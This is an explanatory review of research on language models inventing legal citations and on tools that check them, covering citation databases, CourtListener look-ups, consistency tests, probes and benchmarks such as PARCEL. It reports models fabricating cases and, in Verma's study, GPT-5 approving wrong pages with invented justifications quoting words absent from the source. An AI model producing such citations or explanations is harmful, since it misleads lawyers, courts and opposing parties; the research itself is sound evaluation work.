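The accuracy of all these rates depends on how complete the source of truth is, because gaps in a database can make correct citations look hallucinated. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how large this effect can be. He put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Pro, and kept the 400 answers fixed. He then looked up each cited statute article in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions, and counted it as real if at least one decision in the database cited it.

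The measured hallucination rate was 15–21%, depending on the model, with an early version of the database that held about 467,000 citation records. Ten weeks later the database had grown to 331 million records, and the measured rate for the same answers was 0.1–1.1%.

Ovcharov explains the difference with a simple model. If the database contains a random share $p$ of all citation records, an article that courts have cited $k$ times appears in it with probability

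$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The early version of the database held roughly 0.15% of the records, so an article with 1,000 citations had about a 78% chance of appearing in it, but one with 100 citations had only a 14% chance. Rarely cited articles are therefore more likely to be missing, and a model that cites them appears to have invented them. Ovcharov simulated this effect on the full database without using any information about the models, and the resulting scores were within about two percentage points of the early ones on average.

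He also checked the flags against a separate registry of legislation. The early database had flagged 54 distinct citations in answers from a fifth system, his company's own, and all were real articles. The large database flagged four across all the answers. Two were fabrications with article numbers beyond the end of the code, one was real, and he could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed provision. So the low rates are much closer to the truth, at least on whether the articles exist. With only 100 questions, though, the differences between the four models were too small to rank them.

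The early range was an artefact, but Ovcharov points out that it also looked like independent support for Magesh and colleagues' 17–33%. Their figure measures something else, the rate of answers that were incorrect or misgrounded, although Ovcharov's paper describes it as a rate of false citations.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai statutes, deals with gaps by leaving out citations whose existence it cannot confirm or rule out. It counts a citation as hallucinated only if the law, or the section within it, does not exist. The best models almost never invented a citation, but pooled totals would hide this because two small models, Nemotron 3 Nano and its Omni version, produced most of the invented laws. When the models had a search tool, the 13 proprietary ones had hallucination rates at or near zero, while some small models that rarely or never used the tool invented around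 a fifth of the sections they cited.

A low rate of invented statutes doesn't imply a low rate of invented cases. Articles in a code are numbered in sequence, so a made-up number often matches a real article. Ukraine's Civil Code ends at article 1308, and nearly any lower number would pass an existence check. A made-up case citation is far less likely to match a real case, because the name has to match the number too. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law school graduate checked the authorities that several models had cited in the exam's writing task and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the laws.

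### Models newer than GPT-5.1

The newest models with published hallucination rates for US case law appear to be from late 2025. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others. Most of its legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' set. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. The researchers then took up to five claims from each answer, as many as 1,500 per model, and had GPT-5-mini search the web for the cited sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source was wrong or did not support it.

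GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of its legal claims, Gemini 3 Pro on 46.0% and Opus 4.5 on 44.8%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate to 33.5%. Web search lowered Opus 4.5's rate to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rate with reasoning rose slightly, to 35.6%. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate either. GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% on the low setting, 33.5% on medium and 25.7% on high, and Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% on all three.

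These rates are shares of claims, so they can't be compared directly with the 43% that Magesh and colleagues reported for GPT-4, which was a share of answers. If errors were independent, a rate of 46.4% per claim would leave only about 4% of five-claim answers without an error. The new test is also harder, because it adds follow-up questions and requires a source each time. Fan and colleagues found that models made more mistakes in later turns of a legal conversation. Across the models they examined, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later, which is another reason to doubt that errors are independent.

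GPT-5.2's rate is also hard to compare with the 6.57% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. It is about seven times as high, mainly because a claim in GPT-5.2's test can fail even when the cited case is real, so the difference doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 invents seven times as many cases. Newer models did better within the same test, where GPT-5 without added reasoning had a rate of 52.8%.

The automated judge may add errors of its own. It searches the open web, where some court opinions are hard to find, and a source it can't locate counts against the model. Fan and colleagues compared it with two human readers on about 120 claims. Its verdicts matched theirs on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. But those claims came from answers about scientific papers, so the comparison is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on court opinions.

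The Colombian study includes a later model, GPT-5.4, which had the highest share of correct citations of the 15 models tested, at 90.3%. The lowest share was 23.1%. To count as correct, a citation had to refer to a real source that supported the claim.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, has also tested legal research, though its results can't be turned into a hallucination rate. Its *VLAIR* report of October 2025 used 200 questions on US law supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers from three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers, without knowing who had written which. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and the legal products scored 78–81%. For the quality of their sources, the legal products scored six points higher on average than ChatGPT. Overall, the AI products scored 74–78%, and the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored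 69%.

Subtracting 80 from 100 does not give the hallucination rate, because graders could give partial credit and answers could lose points for omissions as well as errors. Some products also failed to answer a few questions. The results also depend on which products were included. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for the research task in its previous report chose not to take part in this one.

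### Why a list of court cases is not a rate

News reports most often cite the number of court cases in Damien Charlotin's database. It was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and about 1,600 in the AFP report. According to Vaquill, which sells legal software, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 cases in the United States. The database therefore grew by 729 cases in 146 days, or about five a day. Some of these cases may not be recent, because the database also grows when someone finds an older decision.

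*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's list of court decisions, includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions that he describes as judgment calls. He says the list does not track all fake citations. A false citation appears there only if someone notices it, the court writes about it, and the decision reaches Charlotin. The list therefore omits false citations that nobody notices, which do the most harm to the other side.

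What counts as one entry also varies. *Mata* is a single entry, although Charlotin records 18 faults in it, from fabricated cases to a false quotation. An early entry from Brazil concerns a fable that a lawyer co-wrote with ChatGPT and submitted to the country's electoral court, and it involves no case citations.

Calculating a rate requires dividing the count by the number of filings written with AI, which nobody knows. The count can rise even while models get better. Suppose that ten times as many filings involve AI, half as large a share of them contain a false citation, and courts catch the same proportion. The list would then grow five times as fast, even though the rate had halved. The count would rise further if judges learned to look for fake cases, even if the filings didn't change.

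Liu and colleagues plot a running total of such filings, based partly on Charlotin's data, next to their error rates for the eight models. A running total can only go up, so we learn little from its rise. How steeply it rises depends on how many people use AI in court and how closely others check their work, as well as how often the models err. The United States accounts for two-thirds of the entries, but that share also reflects the country's many lawsuits and the many lawyers there who watch for these errors.

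The count is still good evidence that false citations keep reaching courts, and it gives a minimum number of documents that have contained them. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to draw filings at random, look up every citation and find out which filings were written with the use of a model. The last step may be the hardest, because only some courts require people to disclose AI use.

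## Checking whether a cited case exists

Software can automate most of the work of looking up citations. A look-up checker finds each citation in a document, searches for it in a database of court decisions, and compares the case it finds with the one the document names. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a free service for this. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) presented the service as a guardrail for people who write legal text with AI. It could then search nearly ten million citations, and Free Law Project's documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, now gives the number as 18,119,492. The number of decisions is smaller because one decision can have several citations.

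### How a look-up works

The service first finds the citations in the text using eyecite, a program that Free Law Project wrote with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab after analysing more than 50 million American citations. In a sentence about "Obergefell v. Hodges (576 US 644)", eyecite picks out "576 US 644" and records its position in the text.

Next, the service normalises the reporter by replacing the writer's abbreviation with the standard one, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations are ambiguous. The "H." in "1 H. 150" could stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of these reporters have a case at that volume and page.

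The service then searches CourtListener and returns a status code for each citation. Code 200 means it found a decision, and code 300 means it found more than one, as with "1 H. 150". Code 404 means the citation has a valid form but matches nothing in the database. Code 400 means the reporter is unknown, as in the documentation's example "33 Umbrella 422". This is a stronger sign of fabrication than a 404.

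The search uses only the volume, reporter and page, so the program that calls the service still has to compare the case names. There are three main outcomes:

| Citation in the document | Status | Case in CourtListener | Checker's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obergefell v. Hodges, 576 US 644" | 200 | *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Match |
| "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338" | 200 | *Cinel v. Connick* | Mismatch |
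| "1 U.S. 200" | 404 | None | No result |

Free Law Project demonstrates a successful look-up with *Obergefell* and a failed one with "1 U.S. 200", which doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues created the error "Boone v. Vinson" for their test set by renaming *Cinel*.

Case names are hard to compare because lawyers abbreviate them. Liu and colleagues give the example of "FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County", which CourtListener lists under "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". An exact comparison would report a mismatch, so checkers usually accept names that are similar enough. CiteCheck AI, a commercial checker that searches CourtListener, sets its similarity threshold at 80%, according to LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025).

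A similarity threshold can still reject correct citations and accept wrong ones. If a checker measures similarity by how few characters it would have to change to turn one name into the other, the two versions of the police lodge's name are only 66% similar, and it would reject a correct citation. "United States v. Velasquez" and "United States v. Vasquez" are 92% similar, so it would accept one defendant's case as the other's. A checker therefore also needs a list of standard abbreviations and should compare the court and the year.

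The service doesn't look up statutes, law journals, short back-references such as "id.", or any citation without a volume or page number. "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", the invented case from the Nevada lawsuit, has neither, so a checker that relied on this service alone would report nothing wrong with it.

The service also looks up no more than 250 citations per request and marks the rest with code 429. A program that treated every code except 200 as a sign of fabrication would flag all of these unchecked citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, which would take about 17 minutes to look up at the permitted 60 per minute.

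### Why "no result" does not mean "no such case"

A search for a real case can return no result if CourtListener doesn't have the decision, if it has the decision but not the Westlaw or Lexis number the writer used, or if the writer mistyped a digit.

A lookup can also fail because the citation gives a page inside the decision instead of its first page. One of Liu and colleagues' checking agents looked up "130 S. Ct. 608", a page inside the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, and got a 404. It then tried 130 S. Ct. 599, where the decision begins, and found the case. If the service always works this way, it would also return a 404 for "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", which cites a page inside a decision.

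Such gaps are common. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. About 10% of them (2,854) returned no result, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

At that rate, correct citations can outnumber false ones among the failed look-ups. Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations and 1.23% are false, the rate for the best GPT-4o release. Even if all 12 or so false citations return no result, about 101 real ones will also return none, so only 11% of the failed look-ups will be false citations. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the share is 41%. These figures assume that a model cites unlisted cases as often as the lawyers did. If it cites fewer, a failed look-up is stronger evidence of fabrication.

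Liu and colleagues measured how language models handle this problem. Their test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match. They gave the excerpts to six agents, models that can run several searches before deciding. The agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these correct citations as false, and the one built on GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 14 (about 11%) when running on Opus 4.8.

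Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models treat a case's absence from CourtListener as evidence of fabrication, while stronger ones look elsewhere. But model strength doesn't explain the whole pattern. The small Qwen3-8B flagged 46.2% of the citations, while the larger Qwen3.6-27B flagged 62.1%. Qwen3-8B also missed about 40% of the non-existent citations, so it may have flagged fewer citations of every kind.

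Even GPT-5 confirmed only 40 of the 132 citations through other sources, and it left another 33 undecided. It confirmed *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, an unpublished ruling from South Carolina. The look-up returned a 404, but a web search found a federal court document that cited the case by the same number. This is good evidence but not proof, because courts also print fake citations when they sanction the people who filed them.

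Claude Code searched for the opinion itself instead of its Westlaw or Lexis number. This avoids many false alarms, but a real case cited with the wrong Westlaw number could pass.

A checker may also find the case in a free database but not the text or page numbers needed to check the brief against it. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener's copy of *Mohawk* had no page markers, so the GPT-5 agent could confirm the quotations in the brief but not the pages given for them.

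### Canada's free national database

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search, so many people without lawyers can't afford a full check.

The Federation of Law Societies of Canada maintains CanLII, a central, non-profit database that gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts. Its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Ontario's human rights tribunal could therefore say in *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association* (2025) that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that US courts can't reasonably assume the same.

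The more complete a database is, the more likely it is that a failed search means the citation is false. In the example with 1,000 citations and GPT-4o's error rate, the database lacked 10% of the real citations, so only 11% of the failed searches were for false ones. If it lacked 1%, the share would be 55%, and if it lacked only 0.1%, the share would be 93%. A failed search for a recent Canadian case is therefore much stronger evidence of fabrication than a 404 from CourtListener, though this may not hold for cases decided before 2001.

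But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to search it, as Liu and colleagues point out in their blog post. A Canadian who doubts a citation can look it up there by hand, but developers can't build a free checker on it. In the United States, programs can search CourtListener, but its collection is incomplete.

### Checking against past court decisions

A checker can search a citation graph, instead of a catalogue of cases, for evidence that courts have cited the same authority before. The graph links court decisions to the authorities they cite. One example is Ovcharov's database of Ukrainian citations. His companion paper, *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), describes a program that used fixed text patterns to find the citations in 100.7 million decisions in about five hours. Ukrainian courts mostly cite articles of legislation, so the graph can confirm that an article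 exists but not that a case does.

The basic score, which Ovcharov calls citation grounding, is the share of an answer's citations that appear in the graph. An answer with no citations gets a perfect score. He also defined a fuller measure, in which each citation $c$ scores

$$Q(c) = E \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(R + T)$$

Each letter is 1 or 0. $E$ is 1 if the article appears in the graph, $R$ is 1 if at least one decision on a similar question cites it, and $T$ is 1 if it was in force on the relevant date. A fabricated article scores 0 whatever $R$ and $T$ are. A relevant article that had been repealed by that date scores ½.

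The first version of the paper listed four forms of legal hallucination: fabricated provisions, outdated provisions, provisions from the wrong legal system and invalid legal reasoning. But Ovcharov acknowledges in the revised version that he calculated only $E$. That part of the score can't identify repealed law because the graph goes back to 2005, so it still includes an article that courts cited in 2010 even if parliament has since repealed it.

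Gaps in the early graph had inflated the first version's hallucination rates, and a gap could cover a whole subject. For example, an answer about customs violations cited articles 461–466 of the Customs Code, which make up the chapter on liability for such violations. The early graph contained none of these articles, so all six were counted as hallucinated.

In the first version, every flagged article that Ovcharov checked turned out to be real, which was a warning sign. He concluded that the method was cautious and would rarely miss a fabrication. He withdraws that conclusion in the revision, because a checker whose flags are all wrong has given no evidence that it can detect fabrications. Every system had also scored perfectly on constitutional law, because the program accepted all constitutional citations without looking them up.

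Ovcharov estimates that the graph needs about 10 million citation records to bring every model's score within five percentage points of its value on the full graph. The early graph had fewer than half a million. But a larger graph can also accept false citations. Ukraine's constitution has 161 articles, yet the full graph has 356 constitutional entries, some with article numbers that don't exist, so a model that invented one of those numbers would pass the check.

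The first version also reported 98.5% accuracy for a small language model that Ovcharov had trained to tell correct citations from corrupted ones. In the revision he writes that no run with the reported settings exists, and gives 99.7% for the run he did log. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the model detects real errors. Each test pair used the same template with one citation changed, and in about a quarter of the pairs the false article had a number between 9000 and 9999, higher than any in a Ukrainian code. The model could reject those by the length of the number. One type of corruption was supposed to cite laws passed after the decision, but the code that produced it ignored dates, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could detect that error.

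Ovcharov expects gaps to matter more in common law countries, where databases of cases are patchier than databases of statutes, but he hasn't tested this. A graph of American cases would also lack new decisions that no court has cited yet. If a program built the graph from every citation in an opinion, it would include "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", because Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata* gives the citation to explain that the case is fake.

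### Checking without a database

Other methods look for signs of fabrication in the model's own behaviour. A model that has memorised a real case should describe it the same way each time, while invented details should vary. A checker can therefore ask for the same authority several times, or ask repeatedly about one citation (such as which court decided the case and who won), and measure how far the answers agree.

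*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, gives a formula for this. The checker collects $K$ answers, splits each one into a set of claims $S$, and calculates

$$s = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \frac{|S_j \cap S_k|}{|S_j \cup S_k|}$$

The fraction inside the sum is the number of claims that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct claims in the two combined. The score $s$ is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if no two have anything in common. Suppose a checker asks five times for a case on some point, and three answers name the same case while the other two each name a different one. Three of the ten pairs agree, so $s$ is 0.7. If all five answers name the same fake case, $s$ is 0, the same score that a real case such as *Obergefell* would get if all five named it.

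*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) describes a variant called SAC³, which rewords the question each time so that the answers can't match merely because the prompt is the same. Asking the model whether a case is real is a much weaker test. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, it replied that the case existed.

The largest recent test of agreement as a filter used scholarly references, not legal ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic papers, ran each prompt three times, and looked up the 69,557 resulting references in three bibliographic databases. References that a model gave in at least two of the three runs were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Agreement between models was even more informative. References from only one model were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for those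 from two models and 95.6% for those from three or more.

The contrast is probably somewhat too strong. Naser counted a reference as real only if it closely matched a database record. A model with web search rechecked 75 looser matches and judged 71 of them to be real. More than half of the references counted as hallucinated were looser matches, so many of those that appeared only once may be real papers cited with small errors.

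Even if these rates are accurate, they are too low for a court filing. If legal citations behaved the same way, a brief with 20 citations that had all passed the repetition test would still contain about two false ones. With agreement among three models, it would contain about one. Related models also tend to give the same references, so a second model from the same developer adds less evidence than an unrelated one. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15–25%.

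Agreement is an even weaker test of what a case held, since many false holdings passed Dahl and colleagues' contradiction test. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes more generally that many factual hallucinations involve no contradiction, and that repeated sampling requires more computation.

Researchers can also try to detect false citations from a model's internal activity. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models generate 108,000 references to computer science papers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was writing a false author, title, year, venue or digital identifier. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false item as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing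 would score 0.5.

The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the kind of detail they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on any other kind, which is close to guessing. A probe trained to spot false authors could not spot false titles. Chen and colleagues did not test legal citations, but a legal version might therefore need separate probes for the case name, volume, page and court. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

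Probes also need a database to label their training data. Chen and colleagues looked references up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and had GPT-5.4-mini search the web when the catalogue gave no clear match. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample. A probe trained on American cases with labels from CourtListener alone would learn to treat many unpublished decisions as fake. Classifiers that judge only the wording of a reference need such labels too, and Naser's did worse on models it had not been trained on.

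None of these methods can certify that a case exists, because they measure only how a model behaves, and whether a case exists depends on court records. They can help a lawyer decide which citations to look up first, though they will tend to cast doubt on real but obscure cases, which the model recalls poorly and free databases are also more likely to lack. The problem is most extreme for a decision published after the model's training ended. Because the decision was not in the training data, the model's answers about it may vary as much as they would for an invented case, even if the lawyer's citation is correct.

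## Checking whether a real case supports the claim

After a look-up finds the right case, the checker must decide whether it supports the writer's claim. Researchers often use three verdicts for this. A claim is supported if the opinion contains enough to establish it, refuted if the opinion contradicts it, and not found if the opinion does neither. *People v. Lopez* refutes the Lexis+ AI answer that cited it, because *Lopez* overturned the rule in question. The defamation claim about *Blackwell v. Eskin* would count as not found, because the decision contains no ruling on the point.

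A lawyer should remove a citation if the opinion contradicts the claim or simply doesn't support it. A checker needs to find only one conflicting passage to refute the claim, but it has to read the whole opinion to conclude that support is missing.

### How PARCEL makes false claims

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test of this task called PARCEL from decisions of New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Its claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes lawyers put after a citation to say why the case matters, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

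To get the style right, they collected 85 briefs filed in that court and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash extract more than 700 parentheticals. They dropped direct quotations and simple factual notes, which left 180 examples. A model then read 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 and wrote up to ten true claims about each, 849 in all. With the full decisions in front of it, the model distorted these into 1,698 refuted claims and 849 not-found ones, for a total of 3,396. It had seven ways of doing so:

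| False claim | What the model did | Correct verdict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope contradiction | Changed a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
| Logic reversal | Reversed the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | Refuted | 96% |
| Distractor swap | Replaced a statute, judge or party with another from the same opinion | Refuted | 91% |
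| Authority swap | Credited the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| Missing detail | Added a plausible fact that the opinion omits, such as the length of a sentence | Not found | 81% |
| Unaddressed argument | Claimed that the court declined to address an argument it never discussed | Not found | 80% |
| Phantom citation | Added a relevant precedent that the opinion does not cite | Not found | 72% |

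The last column averages the results of seven models, each of which received a full opinion and one claim, with no worked examples.

In PARCEL, a phantom citation is an added precedent that the opinion doesn't discuss. Unlike a fabricated case, the precedent may be real. A program that searched the opinion for the precedent's name could catch many of these errors without a language model.

Phantom citations had the lowest average accuracy, but they were the hardest type for only two of the seven models. Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the seven, got 24% of them right. Without it, the average is about 83% for phantom citations and 84% for unaddressed arguments, so there is little sign that phantom citations are especially hard for better models.

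### The false entailment rate

Overall accuracy treats every mistake alike, although approving a false claim is worse than putting it in the wrong category of false. Demir and Canbaz therefore also report the false entailment rate, the share of unsupported claims that a checker marks as supported. If $y$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}$ is the checker's verdict, with 1 for supported, −1 for refuted and 0 for not found, then

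$$\text{FER} = P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y \in \{-1, 0\})$$

When a checker labels a refuted claim "not found", the lawyer still gets a warning. The mistake lowers the checker's accuracy but doesn't change its false entailment rate, which counts only unsupported claims labeled as supported.

| Model | Accuracy | Refuted claims passed | Not-found claims passed | All false claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
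| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% | 19.2% |

The seven models accepted 15.4% of not-found claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of refuted claims. Llama again accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the not-found figure drops to 9.9% and the refuted figure stays at 4.3%. Every model was worse at detecting missing support than contradictions, though the difference was very small for Gemini 3 Flash. The models rarely rejected supported claims, passing 97.8% of them on average.

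The last column also depends on the mix of claims. PARCEL has two refuted claims for every not-found one, so refuted claims get twice the weight in the overall rate. On that mix, GLM-4.7 looks safer than Kimi K2 Thinking. With equal numbers of each kind, the two would be nearly tied at just over 5%, and on not-found claims alone Kimi does better. Demir and Canbaz chose the two-to-one ratio, so it isn't evidence of which errors are more common in real briefs.

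### True in law but absent from the opinion

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Some involved very small changes, such as a swapped name. In others, the models approved a claim that was legally correct but did not appear in the opinion.

Demir and Canbaz give the example of a claim that describes a case as an "appeal from a criminal conviction involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion never uses those words and only says that a rational jury could have found a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a), which covers leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. PARCEL labels the claim "not found", but most of the models marked it as supported. Demir and Canbaz call this knowledge leakage, because the models relied on what they had learned in training instead of the text.

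A practising lawyer would probably not call the claim an error, and a checker that flagged it would waste the lawyer's time. The opinion identifies the offence by section number, and anyone who looks up the section will see what the offence is. A parenthetical is supposed to tell the reader what kind of case this was, and "leaving the scene" does that better than a number.

Using outside knowledge can still lead a checker to approve a bad citation. If an answer cites *Miranda* for the right to same-sex marriage, the right does exist, but a checker that approved the citation for that reason would be wrong. Outside knowledge explains what the opinion's words mean in the traffic case, whereas here it would add a holding that the opinion doesn't contain. A useful checker has to read opinions with a lawyer's background knowledge without filling in missing holdings. PARCEL's rule of judging by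 the text alone can't be used to test whether a model can do both.

It's unclear how many of PARCEL's labels have this problem, because Demir and Canbaz don't say how many of the 27 claims fit the pattern and report no human check of the labels. Doubtful labels matter most for the best models, because they make few mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 88 claims labeled false. If 20 of those were actually supported, its false entailment rate would be 2.7% instead of 3.5%.

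### When a model writes the test

PARCEL labels each claim according to the instruction given to the model that wrote it. If the model was asked for a claim with no support in the opinion, the claim is labelled not found, even if the model failed to follow the instruction. Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked first as a checker, is also the only model Demir and Canbaz name in describing how they built the dataset. If it wrote the false claims, it may have had an advantage in recognising them.

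*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) used a Qwen model to write 10,471 claims from expert summaries of US Supreme Court cases. As a safeguard, a model from a different family, Google's Gemma, compared each claim with its summary and rejected 14%. Two people read 638 of the claims that remained after further filtering and approved 574, though they also rejected claims for being unclear or for identifying the case. An attorney who reviewed 50 claims found nothing wrong with them.

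Putta and colleagues also noticed that their false claims were easy to recognise by their form. The first drafts averaged 212 characters and were full of conditions, so a checker could have picked them out without reading the case. Putta and colleagues had the model shorten the claims to about 108 characters. Demir and Canbaz don't report a similar check on PARCEL.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, first had a model alter the text around real citations. The model often changed passages that belonged to other citations, so Verma switched to fixed rules that altered only the citation. One rule replaced the cited case with another, and a second kept the case but changed the page. Three legal analysts, who did not see the labels, agreed with 84–88% of them.

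The checkers received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. Across 14 model configurations, they caught 93–100% of citations swapped for a case from an unrelated document. When the replacement came from earlier in the same document, and so usually dealt with related law, they caught 74–93%. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Those rates are probably a little low, because some of the altered pages may still support the claim.

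This is far worse than the results on PARCEL, even though the models tested included newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks differ in that a wrong page of the right case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same doctrine. Verma found that models treated this overlap as support. In one altered citation, a quotation about reading statements "in context" pointed to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and wrote that the page explicitly made the point, attributing to it words that do not appear there. GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it approved, which could easily mislead a lawyer who read the explanation but not the page.

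An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. When GPT-5 approved a wrong page for a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time.

Models that caught more errors also tended to raise more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but flagged 35% of the valid citations, while Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. When Verma told the models to look for the quoted words and for support on the specific page, every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more valid citations. Verma concludes that the instruction made the models more sceptical but no better at telling wrong pages from valid citations.

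The results on court opinions are somewhat better. In 13 of the 14 configurations, the share of wrong pages caught rose by more than the share of valid citations flagged. Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more wrong pages and flagged only 1 point more valid citations. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 19 points more wrong pages but flagged 25 points more valid citations.

### Do language models agree with lawyers?

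Ma (2025) is more optimistic about using a language model as the judge. For the Princeton senior thesis *Fact or Fiction?*, Ma gave five models a legal question, an AI-written answer and the sources it cited, and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. Some answers had planted errors, and others were real output from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than three Llama models, and Ma concluded that these two could reliably serve as automated evaluators. The thesis's abstract gives no error rates to compare with PARCEL's.

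The conditions also differ. A PARCEL checker compares one sentence with one opinion, while Ma's judges had to compare a whole answer with all its sources. The judges had more to read, but they could correctly reject an answer by finding only one of its errors. The Westlaw answers are better evidence about practice than PARCEL's claims, because nobody planted the errors in them.

A judge model also has to be more reliable to clear a single citation than to evaluate a research tool. Its estimate of a tool's error rate can be accurate even if it misjudges some answers, as long as the mistakes roughly cancel out. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* used a language model to judge free-text answers. The judge's ranking of 15 models and the human experts' ranking each had a correlation above 0.88 with the study's main ranking. That is good evidence that the judge can tell stronger models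 from weaker ones, but a lawyer with one doubtful citation needs the verdict on that citation to be right.

Agreement on individual items is lower, and it depends on the measure. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared models with human raters at Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. The raters scored how relevant a passage was to a query from 1 to 4. GPT-4o gave the same score as the humans 56% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.35. But Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses and is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.78. These figures don't apply to a pass-or-fail citation check, which would count some near misses as matches and others as errors.

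*AppellateGen* (2026) tests how well models write appeal judgments. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.452 between the experts and the model judge on the categorical part of the task. It calls this agreement substantial, but by the usual convention it is moderate.

The direction of the disagreements also matters. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked whether a model's reasoning covered the right legal issues and agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the lawyers and accepted legal concepts that were similar but different. Overlap in subject misled Verma's models in a similar way.

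*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite on questions about statutes. Its judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that human raters called incorrect, but rejected 15% of those they called correct, often because an answer was right but lacked detail. The judge could compare each answer with an official one. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who relied on the official answers rather than legal training. A citation checker has no official answer, so it may not be as strict.

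The strongest result in favour of model judges comes from *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams. Three legal experts and an ensemble of language models graded 50 answers. The researchers left out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or the ensemble came closer to the average of the other two. The ensemble was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. Part of its advantage probably comes from averaging, since the combined score of several models varies less than one person's. But the experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.70, so a single lawyer is an imperfect standard too.

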